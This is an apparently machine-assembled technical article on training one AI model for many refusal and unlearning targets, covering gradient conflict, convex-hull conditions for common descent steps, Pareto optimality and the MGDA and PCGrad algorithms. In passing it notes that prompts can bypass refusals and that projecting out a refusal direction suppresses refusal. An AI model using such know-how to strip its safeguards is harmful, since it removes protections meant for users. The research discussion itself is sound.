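# Imposing Many Refusal and Removal Targets on One AI Model: Gradient Conflict, Pareto Trade-offs and Subspace Methods

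## Refusal targets, removal targets and the ways they can conflict

Developers of large AI models often alter a model after its main training so that it refuses certain requests or stops reproducing certain knowledge. A *refusal target* is a kind of request that the model should decline, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A *removal target* is a piece of knowledge or a concept that the model should lose, such as the text of a song or the ability to imitate a painter. Work on removal targets is called *machine unlearning*. A model in public use tends to accumulate many targets, and training for all of them changes the same parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. An update that serves one target can therefore undo another, or damage abilities that developers meant to keep.

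### Why targets accumulate

Harm policies are the most familiar source of refusal targets. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which documents a Korean and English language model, lists 38 risk categories, from child safety and weapons to fraud and surveillance. The developers wanted different behaviour in different categories. They trained the model to refuse requests with clear harmful intent, but to answer people who mention self-harm with support and crisis contacts. They also added harmless questions that look dangerous, to prevent *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request. In a later phase they mixed reasoning problems back in so that the safety training would not weaken the model's reasoning.

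Individuals can also request removal under privacy law. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, applies the European right to erasure to AI models from which someone could extract personal data. A developer may decline a request when the cost is disproportionate. Requests arrive one at a time, but the regulator accepts periodic retraining that handles several together, or output filters when retraining is not feasible. Researchers face the same choice between handling all targets in one procedure (*joint removal*) and handling them one after another (*sequential removal*).

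Copyright holders bring claims over lists of works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The judgment was open to appeal. The same court has since ruled against the music generator Suno over six sample compositions (The Freelance, 2026, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*).

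Dangerous knowledge is another kind of target. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) names cybersecurity, virology, chemistry and nuclear engineering as fields where hazardous knowledge and useful science share foundations. Targets also differ in breadth. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget everything about a person, a book or a capability. The broader requests are harder because knowledge about one entity overlaps with knowledge about others.

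### Refusing is not removing

The Munich order covers the model as well as its outputs. A model that declines to recite a lyric may still contain it.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains how refusal and deletion each fail. A refusal mechanism that leaves the parameters unchanged fails once an attacker finds a prompt that bypasses it. Deletion by training usually lowers the probability of particular answer words. This can leave the underlying knowledge in place, and it can make the model produce gibberish because the training doesn't specify which words should become more likely instead.

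Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a stricter standard. The *forget set* $F$ is the part of the training data $D$ whose influence should disappear, and the *retain set* is the rest. Exact unlearning means that the altered model has the same statistical distribution as a model trained from scratch without $F$. Few experiments on language models meet that standard or even test for it. Yoon and colleagues point out that the usual test is whether the model still gives the original answers to a fixed set of questions, and a model that refuses everything would pass. So "removed" mostly means that the model no longer showed the target in the experimenters' tests.

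### Losses, gradients and projections

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model is from the behaviour its developers want. If a model refuses a bomb-making request with probability 0.5, the standard loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$; at probability 0.9 it is about 0.11. A *gradient* lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps against the gradient to reduce the loss.

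Imagine a model with only two parameters and two targets, A and B, whose loss gradients are

$$g_A = (5, 0), \qquad g_B = (-3, 4).$$

The *dot product* multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results: $5 \times (-3) + 0 \times 4 = -15$. The *cosine* is the dot product divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths, which are both 5: $-15 / (5 \times 5) = -0.6$. Cosines range from $-1$ (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

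A step against $g_A$ with a step size of 0.01 changes the parameters by $(-0.05, 0)$. The change in any loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step, so A's loss falls by about 0.25 and B's rises by about 0.15. This is *gradient conflict*, a negative dot product between two targets' gradients, which means that a small gradient step for one raises the loss of the other.

One response is *projection*, which removes the part of $g_A$ that lies along $g_B$. That part is $\frac{-15}{25}\, g_B = (1.8, -2.4)$, and subtracting it leaves $(3.2, 2.4)$, which is perpendicular to $g_B$. A step of the same size in the opposite direction to this vector lowers A's loss by 0.16 and leaves B's unchanged, to a first approximation.

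Adding the gradients also works here. The sum is $(2, 4)$, and a step against it lowers both losses by 0.10. So even when two gradients conflict, there can be a *common descent step*, a small update that lowers every target's loss. Such a step exists unless the model is at a *Pareto stationary* point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

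A model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, depend on the input. Each layer often computes thousands of activations for each word, which form a vector in a space of many dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the input. The *refusal direction* is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it should refuse and on ordinary prompts. Engineers can add it to the activations to cause refusal, or remove their component along it to suppress refusal.

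Suppose three targets have the directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. All three lie in one plane, so the *subspace* they span, meaning the set of all their combinations, has only two dimensions. With thousands of dimensions nobody can see this by eye, but *singular value decomposition* can reveal it. The method takes the directions, stacked as the rows of a table, and returns perpendicular axes in order of how much of the directions' total squared length each axis captures. In this example the first axis captures 76%, the second 24% and the third nothing. The *effective rank* is the number of axes needed to capture most of the squared length, which is two here, or one if 76% counts as "most".

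The *null space* for a chosen set of inputs contains the directions in which a weight update does not change the outputs on those inputs. For example, if the third coordinate of a layer's inputs is always zero, an engineer can change the weights that multiply it without changing the layer's outputs on those inputs.

### Pareto optimality

A hypothetical model has three versions, scored on two objectives where lower is better. P answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 8% of harmless ones. Q answers 4% and refuses 15%. R answers 12% and refuses 9%. P is better than R on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose R. P and Q are *Pareto optimal* among the three because no alternative to either is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Choosing between them requires judging whether it matters more to answer fewer harmful requests or to refuse fewer harmless ones.

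A *weighted sum* expresses that judgement in one number. With equal weights, P scores 18 and Q scores 19, so P is better because its score is lower. If harmful answers count double, the scores become 28 and 23, and Q is better. In training, each loss is multiplied by a fixed weight, and the model is adjusted to lower the total.

### Two conflicts that look alike

A target can conflict with the model's general ability or with another target. Both conflicts show up as "unlearning made things worse", and people easily confuse them, but a developer with a single target can only have the first kind.

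*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) works out when that conflict is unavoidable. Unlike in the example above, a positive dot product between the two gradients means conflict here, because the goal is to raise the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The paper fixes a maximum step length and requires each step to raise the forget loss by a set amount. Above a certain dot product, no permitted step can do this without also raising the retain loss. If each step must achieve 60% of the largest rise possible in one step, the threshold is a cosine of 0.8. This limit applies to one small step at a time. It formalizes the intuition that forgetting harms retained performance more when the forget set resembles the retain set.

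How much retained knowledge a model loses also depends on the unlearning method. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, divided the accuracy lost on the retain set by the accuracy lost on the forget set. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.28 for plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget text. It was 1.30 for training on invented replacement facts, which means the model lost more accuracy on the retain set than on the forget set.

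An experiment on an image generator shows that the two conflicts do not always occur together. *Concept Acupuncturist* measured how often erasure succeeded when a concept was erased alone and when it was erased as one of a pair. It also measured image quality using FID, a statistical distance from reference images (lower is better).

| Concept | Other concept erased | Success, alone → in the pair | FID, alone → in the pair |
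|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Van Gogh's style | 98.0% → 98.4% | 89.8 → 106.1 |
| Van Gogh's style | Nudity | 92.4% → 92.8% | 77.3 → 86.2 |
| Church | Parachute | 80% → 64% | 47.1 → 66.6 |
| Parachute | Church | 40% → 42% | 50.6 → 66.6 |

In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), nudity and Van Gogh's style occupy different blocks of the network. Erasing both worked as well as erasing either alone, but the images got worse, so general ability declined with no sign of conflict between the targets. Church and parachute share a block, and erasing both also weakened the erasure of church by 16 points. The paper still describes both concepts as effectively suppressed, which seems overstated for church. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a block, because the pairs involve different concepts and the experimenters erased church and parachute one after the other.

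Targets can interfere with each other even when they don't push the model in opposite directions. *BEND* (2026) removes memorised images from image generators, which memorise some images more strongly than others. If every image is removed with the same pressure, the easy ones are pushed too far, which ruins quality before the hard ones disappear. BEND therefore checks each image at intervals, stops pushing on those that are gone, and resumes if one comes back. When targets are removed one after another, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed early can resurface during later training on unrelated data. The paper's own method avoided this across four topics, so resurfacing is not inevitable.

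### Three places to look for a conflict

**Loss gradients.** Ye and colleagues computed cosines between the gradients of pairs of training passages about a person the model should forget. Fewer than 10% of pairs conflicted when the passages were true. Nearly half did when the passages contained invented replacement facts, because one passage might say Stephen King was born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. All these pairs belong to a single target, so the results show that careless training data creates conflict but don't measure how often different targets conflict.

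*Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared the gradients of three objectives: removing a topic while keeping general ability, keeping neighbouring topics, and resisting attacks that start the model's reply with the first words of a forbidden answer. The cosines between these gradients were 0.04 to 0.08. The paper calls such gradients conflicting, but by the definition above they are nearly independent. The objectives still interfered with each other in the trained model. The paper measured the gradients early in training and mainly in the last three layers, so it could easily have missed conflict that developed later or in other layers.

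A *task vector* is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and its original weights. Developers can train separate edits and add their task vectors together. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) cites a line of work on conflicts among task vectors. If one target's edit raises a weight by 0.3 and another's lowers it by 0.2, the merged edit raises it by 0.1, which suits neither target. An edit hurts general ability when it falls outside the null space of ordinary inputs. A gradient predicts the effect of the next small training step, while a task vector records the total change over thousands of steps, so two targets may conflict by one measure but not the other.

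*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies models trained to forget hazardous knowledge by shifting their activations along a chosen direction. Adding the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, a loss of general ability. Projecting it out made them stop refusing harmful instructions, so the removal target undid a refusal target. A random direction had little effect on refusal. Overlap in activation space causes conflict when the same direction governs two inputs that the model should treat differently. If the model should refuse both kinds of request, a shared direction may help.

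### What happens as targets multiply

Let $K$ be the number of targets. The Solar Open model's 38 categories form 703 pairs, any of which might conflict. Developers can organise the work in two ways.

A *per-target formulation* gives each target its own loss term, direction, projection or adapter (a small set of added weights), then adds these up or applies them in turn. A *subspace formulation* merges the targets' directions into a joint subspace and applies a single operation to it.

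A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Take the activation $(1, 1, 1)$ and the target directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Projecting out the first direction gives $(0, 1, 1)$. Projecting out the second from the result gives $(-0.48, 0.64, 1)$, which again has a component along the first direction. Projecting out the plane spanned by both directions gives $(0, 0, 1)$, which has no component along either, but this also removes any other information in that plane that the model was using.

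Which formulation works better for large $K$ depends on how much the targets' directions overlap in real models. If dozens of targets share a handful of directions, one joint operation could handle them all with modest damage to the rest of the model. If each target adds its own direction, the joint subspace grows in proportion to $K$, and removing it does increasing damage. It is not yet known how quickly failures increase with $K$, or whether merging the targets slows that increase.

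## When one update can improve every target

In the earlier two-parameter example, the gradients of A and B conflicted, yet a step against their sum lowered both losses. Two targets have such a step except in the rare cases where a gradient is zero or the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With three or more targets, there may be no step that lowers every loss, even when each pair of targets has a step that lowers both of its losses.

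### The convex-hull condition

Let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be the loss gradients of $K$ targets. If training changes the parameters by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\eta$ a small step size, the loss on target $i$ changes by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot d$. The step lowers every loss if $g_i \cdot d > 0$ for all $i$.

The *convex hull* of the gradients is the set of all their weighted averages, $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. For two gradients it is the line segment joining their tips, and for three it is usually a filled triangle. A common descent step exists exactly when the zero vector lies outside the hull.

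First suppose that zero lies inside the convex hull of the gradients. Then some weighted average of the gradients is zero, and for any direction $d$ the same weighted average of the numbers $g_i \cdot d$ is zero too. Those numbers can't all be positive, so no step lowers every loss.

Now suppose that zero lies outside, and let $v$ be the point of the hull closest to zero. A small move from $v$ towards any gradient $g_i$ stays inside the hull, so it cannot lead closer to zero. This requires $v \cdot (g_i - v) \ge 0$, which rearranges to

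$$g_i \cdot v \;\ge\; \|v\|^2 > 0 .$$

A step against $v$ therefore lowers every loss by at least about $\eta \|v\|^2$. In the earlier example, $v$ is the midpoint of $(5,0)$ and $(-3,4)$, which is $(1,2)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 5, which equals its squared length.

*Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2021) credits Désidéri with showing in 2012 that the hull contains a common descent direction. His algorithm, MGDA, repeatedly steps against $v$. A later algorithm, PCGrad, projects conflicting gradients pair by pair. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (Liu and Vicente, 2021) calls the step against $v$ the steepest common descent direction. Among steps of the same length, this step gives the least-improved target the largest improvement.

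Zero lies inside the hull exactly when the model is Pareto stationary. Three gradients of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this can happen:

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \quad g_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \quad g_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87).$$

The three gradients add up to zero, so their average is zero. Any two of these targets can improve together. A step against $g_1 + g_2$ with a step size of 0.01 lowers the first two losses by 0.005 each but raises the third by 0.01. No step can lower all three losses, because the three changes always add up to zero. Rescaling the losses doesn't help. If a developer doubles the third loss, its gradient doubles, and halving its weight relative to the others brings the weighted average back to zero.

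Pareto stationarity rules out improving every target at once to first order, but some targets may still be able to improve without making the others worse. Suppose that two of a model's 38 refusal categories have exactly opposite gradients. Putting half the weight on each gives an average of zero, so the model is Pareto stationary for all 38 categories. A step perpendicular to those two gradients might still improve the other 36 categories without changing the pair's losses to first order.

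Researchers often measure conflict one layer at a time, which can hide an update that would improve every target. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) divides the parameters into buckets and defines stationarity separately for each bucket. Suppose there are two buckets with one parameter each, and two targets with gradients $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The gradients have opposite signs in each bucket, so changing either parameter alone lowers one loss and raises the other. But lowering both parameters by 0.01 lowers both losses by 0.01, because each loss falls by 0.02 from one change and rises by 0.01 from the other.

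### How little conflict is enough

Suppose that all $K$ gradients have length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine $c$. The squared length of their average is the sum of all $K^2$ dot products divided by $K^2$. Of those products, $K$ are a gradient with itself, which gives 1, and the other $K(K-1)$ equal $c$:

$$\left\| \frac{1}{K}\sum_i g_i \right\|^2 = \frac{K + K(K-1)c}{K^2} = \frac{1 + (K-1)c}{K}.$$

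This is zero when $c = -1/(K-1)$. For three targets that is $-0.5$, the 120-degree case. At a cosine of $-0.1$, no single update can improve all of 11 targets. At $-0.01$, which would look like no conflict between two targets, no single update can improve all of 101.

The calculation also holds for unequal cosines if $c$ is the average over all pairs, because only the sum of the dot products matters. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine can't be lower than $-1/(K-1)$, which is about $-0.027$ for 38 targets. With many targets, an average cosine close to zero is therefore weak evidence that they are compatible, because the lowest possible value is also close to zero. A higher average doesn't guarantee that one step will improve every target either, since a few strongly opposed targets can make that impossible.

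The formula also shows how much progress each target loses when all the targets share a step. When the cosines are equal, the average gradient is the shortest vector in the hull. A step of length 1 against it gives each target $\sqrt{(1+(K-1)c)/K}$ of the first-order progress from a step of length 1 against that target's own gradient. This fraction is $1/\sqrt{K}$ when the gradients are perpendicular ($c = 0$).

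| Cosine of every pair | 2 targets | 10 targets | 38 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 44% | 35% | 33% |
| 0 | 71% | 32% | 16% | 10% |
| −0.01 | 70% | 30% | 13% | 1% |
| −0.1 | 67% | 10% | impossible | impossible |

At these values, the sign of the cosine hardly matters with two targets but matters a great deal with 100. At a cosine of 0.1, progress levels off at $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, as the developer adds targets. At zero, every target still improves, but by less with each added target. At $-0.01$, progress has almost gone by 100 targets. For the small positive cosines that Zhong and colleagues found between three unlearning objectives, the formula puts each objective's progress at 60% to 62%, slightly more than the 58% for perpendicular gradients.

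A shared step still improves each target more than taking turns does. If a developer divides a path of length 1 into $K$ equal steps and takes one for each of $K$ perpendicular targets, each target gets only $1/K$ of the progress it would get if the whole path were used for it alone. For 100 targets that is 1%, compared with 10% for the shared step.

### Random gradients

Real gradients don't all have the same cosine. A theorem by the mathematician James Wendel covers the opposite extreme, in which the directions are random. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a new proof of it. For $K$ random vectors in $n$ dimensions, the probability that zero lies outside their convex hull is

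$$P(K, n) = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \binom{K-1}{j}.$$

The theorem requires that reversing the sign of any of the vectors leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It also requires that any $n$ of them are linearly independent with probability 1, meaning that none of those $n$ is a linear combination of the others. The vectors don't have to be statistically independent, and their lengths don't matter.

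*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) rewrites $P(K, n)$ as the probability of getting at most $n-1$ heads in $K-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If the gradients of 20 targets vary in only 10 effective dimensions, the probability that a common descent step exists equals the probability of getting at most 9 heads in 19 tosses, which is one half.

| Targets ($n = 10$) | Probability of a common descent step |
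|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 38 | 0.1% |

When the number of targets $K$ is at most the dimension $n$, a step that improves every target is certain to exist because the vectors are linearly independent. The probability then falls as $K$ grows, reaching one half at $K = 2n$, and the fall is steeper relative to $n$ in higher dimensions. For $n = 100$, the probability is about 99.9% with 160 targets and 0.5% with 240.

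Real gradients violate the symmetry assumption, since nothing makes a target's gradient as likely to point one way as the opposite way. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) describes a result by Wagner and Welzl that if vectors are drawn independently from a single distribution with a density, asymmetry can only make a common step more likely. Wendel's figure is therefore the lowest possible probability of a common step in that case. For instance, if all refusal targets share some component that makes the model decline, their gradients lean the same way and zero is more likely to fall outside the hull.

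Developers don't choose their targets independently, though. They may add "answer chemistry homework" because they have already added "refuse questions about chemical weapons". The two gradients may then be opposed by design, a case that Wagner and Welzl's guarantee doesn't cover.

The update directions for ordinary skills can be far from symmetric noise. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, science, coding and logic, then compared the total changes in its weights. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the cosines between these changes ranged in size from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and some pairs, such as mathematics and coding, pointed in opposite directions. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, the average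 cosine was around 0.00001. Random vectors with millions of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so only the reinforcement-learning updates resemble the random case. Because the same four tasks produced both patterns, the overlap depends on the training method as well as the targets.

### Billions of parameters

An obvious objection is that a language model has billions of parameters, while a developer has perhaps dozens of targets. A few dozen gradients will then almost surely be linearly independent, so no weighted average of them can be zero and a common descent step always exists. Wendel's theorem, with $n$ in the billions, likewise gives a 100% probability that such a step exists.

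The argument is correct as far as it goes, but it concerns only the existence of a step. A small example shows why training can still stall. Take a model with three parameters and three targets. The loss of each target is half the squared distance from its ideal point, and the ideal points are

$$a_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87,\, 0), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87,\, 0).$$

Training starts at $(0, 0, 1)$, where all three losses are 1. The gradients are linearly independent, and the shortest vector in their hull is $(0, 0, 1)$, so lowering the third parameter reduces all three losses. With a step size of 0.1, each step against the shortest vector reduces that parameter by 10%. After 44 steps it is below 0.01 and the losses are just above 0.5. The gradients are still linearly independent and a common step still exists, but it can barely reduce the losses further. At the limit, $(0,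 0, 0)$, the gradients are 120 degrees apart.

In this example, the length of the shortest vector equals the model's distance from the triangle formed by the three ideal points. A billion extra parameters would only add more directions in which the targets agree, and training would use those up too. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) makes a similar point. Its convergence proof assumes that the gradients are linearly independent except at Pareto stationary points, and concludes that training approaches a point where they become dependent. Linear independence is therefore a reasonable assumption early in training, but not near the end.

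The objection is stronger when the targets are compatible. If each target is satisfied by a large region of parameter space, and the regions overlap, training can reach a model that satisfies them all. Every gradient is zero there, so the model is Pareto stationary, but this is harmless because every target is already met. Extra parameters make an overlap more plausible. Zhu and colleagues' experiment supports this. Supervised fine-tuning on the four skills one after another lowered all four scores, with logic falling from 31% to 9%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the four raised all of them, with logic rising to 34%. Some of the gains were within the margin of error, but the collapse in the sequential run clearly didn't come from a shortage of parameters.

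**Low effective rank.** Independent gradients may still lie almost entirely within a few dimensions. The common step must then rely on their small components outside those dimensions, so it makes little progress. *Neural Thickets* (2026) summarises evidence that fine-tuning needs few dimensions, including a study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning with only 13 parameters changed. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) cites earlier work to argue that gradients have low effective rank during fine-tuning but not during pretraining.

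In contrast, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, sampled gradients from a mixture of five language tasks and found that the rank did not plateau up to 256 samples. Their original test of whether the rank was at most 32 had used only 32 samples, and they point out that it could not have failed, because 32 vectors never span more than 32 dimensions. Both sets of findings can be true, because training can succeed inside a small subspace even if the gradients don't lie in it. None of this work measured refusal or removal targets, so the 10 effective dimensions in the table above are only an illustration.

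**Curvature.** Gradients predict only the effect of small steps. Let $L$ be an upper limit on how fast any target's gradient changes per unit of distance. After a step $-\eta v$ against the shortest hull vector, the change in each loss is at most

$$-\eta \|v\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2 \|v\|^2 .$$

The second term is the possible damage from curvature. The step size $\eta = 1/L$ gives the best guarantee, lowering every loss by at least $\|v\|^2/(2L)$. For a single target with a gradient of length 1, the guaranteed decrease would be $1/(2L)$. The guarantee is proportional to the square of the shared progress. With 100 perpendicular targets, it is one hundredth of the single-target guarantee, and if each pair of gradients instead has a cosine of $-0.01$, it is one ten-thousandth.

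Curvature also makes targets interfere when a developer trains on them in turn. A step of size $\eta$ for target A changes B's gradient by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, where the matrix $H_B$ (the Hessian) describes how B's gradient varies with the parameters. Training on A then B leads to a different model from training on B then A, and the difference is approximately

$$\eta^2 \left( H_B g_A - H_A g_B \right).$$

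Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this in nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. The effect of a single step stayed close to what the gradient predicted at every step size they tried. For pairs of tasks, the step size at which the order of the tasks began to matter varied by a factor of about 1,000. In more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair, it fell within the range where single steps were still predictable. They also found that the subspace spanned by the tasks' gradients rotated within 16 to 80 training steps, so a common descent direction soon becomes outdated.

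Developers estimate gradients from samples of data, so the estimates are noisy. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared gradients from 200 examples with gradients from 1,000 examples for 100 vision-and-language tasks and found an average cosine of 0.847. At that cosine, the component of the 200-example gradient perpendicular to the 1,000-example gradient is 53% as long as the full 200-example gradient.

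Errors of this size can hide that a model is stationary. Suppose that 20 targets have true gradients of equal length that average to zero, and that their sampling errors are unrelated. The sampled gradients then average to the mean of the errors, which has a length of about $0.53/\sqrt{20}$, or 12% of a typical gradient. A common descent step therefore exists on the sampled examples, but it doesn't lower the true losses overall, because their changes still add up to zero.

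Noise also distorts the step when real progress is possible. Liu and Vicente showed that the shortest hull vector is biased, even when the estimate of each gradient is right on average, because the weights depend on the same noisy estimates they multiply. Sums with fixed weights don't have this bias. In a test with two objectives and four parameters, larger samples reduced the bias, and using all the data eliminated it.

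### When almost every solution is Pareto optimal

When training stalls, gradient methods don't guarantee that a neural network has reached Pareto optimality, where improving one target further would make another worse. According to the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), their convergence proofs establish only Pareto stationarity, and a stationary point can be worse than some other solution on every objective. The single-target equivalent is getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

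Even true Pareto optimality means less as the number of targets grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, demonstrated this with NK-landscapes, a family of artificial optimisation problems. Each solution was a string of ten binary choices, giving 1,024 solutions per problem. Each choice contributed a random amount to each objective, and a solution's score on an objective was the average of its ten contributions. They generated 30 such problems and counted the Pareto-optimal solutions as they increased the number of objectives.

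| Objectives | Share of solutions that are Pareto optimal |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 5% |
| 7 | about 50% |
| 20 | over 99% |

The share rises because, as objectives are added, one solution rarely beats another on all of them. If two solutions are random, the $m$ objectives are unrelated and ties are ignored, each solution has a $1/2^m$ probability of beating the other on every objective. The probability that either one does so is $1/2^{m-1}$, which is 1 in 2 for two objectives, 1 in 64 for seven, and 1 in 524,288 for 20. With only 1,023 rivals, a solution scored on 20 objectives is very unlikely to have one that beats it on all 20.

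When only a few solutions are compared, most of them become Pareto optimal with far fewer objectives. When Allmendinger and colleagues drew ten solutions at random, about 30% were Pareto optimal within the group for two objectives, and more than 90% for six. A developer who compares ten versions of a model on six unrelated targets should therefore expect nearly all of them to be Pareto optimal, even if they differ only by chance.

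The exact percentages don't carry over to AI models, because the space of possible weights is continuous and the objectives are related. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation between objectives makes it more likely that one solution beats another outright, and negative correlation makes it less likely. Refusal targets are probably positively correlated with one another, since a more cautious model refuses more of everything, which would slow the growth. Adding a target against over-refusal has the opposite effect, because it conflicts with the refusal targets. A model that refuses every request has the best possible score on all 38 harm categories, so it is Pareto optimal unless another available model also refuses every harmful request and answers some harmless ones.

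*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a Pareto solution may still be unacceptable on a critical task. A developer therefore has to specify which trade-offs are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum failure rate for each target. Mahapatra and Rajan instead let the developer choose the ratios between the losses, then look for a Pareto-optimal model with those ratios. If child safety has ten times the priority of spam, their method looks for a model whose child-safety loss is one tenth of its spam loss.

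## Algorithms for combining conflicting gradients, and whether they beat a weighted sum

Even when a common descent step exists, a developer still has to find it, and there are usually many to choose from. The best-known algorithms all multiply the targets' gradients by weights, add them up and step against the result. They differ in how they choose the weights. Two gradients are enough to show the differences:

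$$g_1 = (1, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-6, 8).$$

The second gradient is ten times as long as the first, and their cosine is $-0.6$. As before, training changes the parameters by $-\eta d$. The update's *progress* on target $i$ is $g_i \cdot d$, and if this is negative, the loss for that target rises.

### The weighted sum

The simplest method fixes positive weights $w_i$ before training and minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on target $i$. Its update is

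$$d = \sum_i w_i\, g_i .$$

With equal weights, the update in the example is the average, $(-2.5, 4)$. Progress is 47 on target 2 and $-2.5$ on target 1, so the loss for target 1 rises.

A weighted sum with different weights can improve both targets. If target 1 gets a share $w$ of the weight and target 2 gets the rest, progress is $7w - 6$ on target 1 and $100 - 106w$ on target 2. Both are positive when $w$ is between 86% and 94%. But the developer has to know suitable weights in advance, and the best weights may change during training.

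Any model that minimises a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a model that was at least as good on every loss and better on one would have a lower total. Neural network training may not reach the minimum, so in practice the guarantee is only Pareto stationarity.

The main advantage of a weighted sum is that it needs little computation and memory. However many targets there are, each step takes one *backward pass*, which runs through the network in reverse to compute a gradient, and stores one gradient.

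### MGDA: the shortest vector in the hull

MGDA recomputes the weights at every step so that the weighted average of the gradients is as short as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

For two targets there is a formula for the weight on target 1:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{106}{113} \approx 0.94 .$$

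If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead. The update in the example is about $(0.57, 0.50)$, and progress is 0.57 on both targets. By the convex-hull argument, an MGDA step improves every target unless the model is already Pareto stationary.

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA to deep networks. Their solver starts with equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight to the target that the current combined gradient improves least. It uses only the $K \times K$ table of dot products between gradients, so it is fast even for a large network. The slow part is computing the gradients, which takes $K$ backward passes. Storing 38 gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 532 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

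Sener and Koltun also offer a shortcut for networks in which all tasks share an internal representation of the input. They take gradients with respect to that representation instead of the parameters, which needs only one backward pass. This works well when every photograph in a dataset has a label for every task, but it would work badly for refusal targets that each have their own prompts. The gradients for different targets would have no non-zero entries in common, so their dot products would all be zero and the shortcut would not reveal any conflicts.

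MGDA has another weakness when there are many targets. Each gradient is a point in the hull, so the update, which is the shortest vector in the hull, can't be longer than the shortest gradient. If target 1 is almost met and its gradient has shrunk to a length of 0.01, the update is at most 0.01 long, even if target 2 still has a gradient of length 10. If one gradient reaches zero, MGDA stops, whatever the state of the other 37 targets. Programmers usually rescale the gradients first, which helps with unequal lengths, but the update still shrinks as the model approaches a stationary point where the gradients oppose one another.

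### PCGrad: projecting each conflicting pair

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, which leaves gradients alone unless they conflict. For each target $i$, the algorithm goes through the other targets in random order. Whenever the current version of $g_i$ has a negative dot product with $g_j$, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j .$$

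The update is the sum of the results. In the example, $g_1$ becomes $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(0, 8)$, so the update is $(0.64, 8.48)$. Progress is 0.64 on target 1 and 64 on target 2, so both losses fall, but the second falls a hundred times as much.

Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to a "tragic triad" of conflicting directions, very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, rather than to conflict alone. When all three occur together, a step helps the dominant task less than the gradients indicate and harms the other task more.

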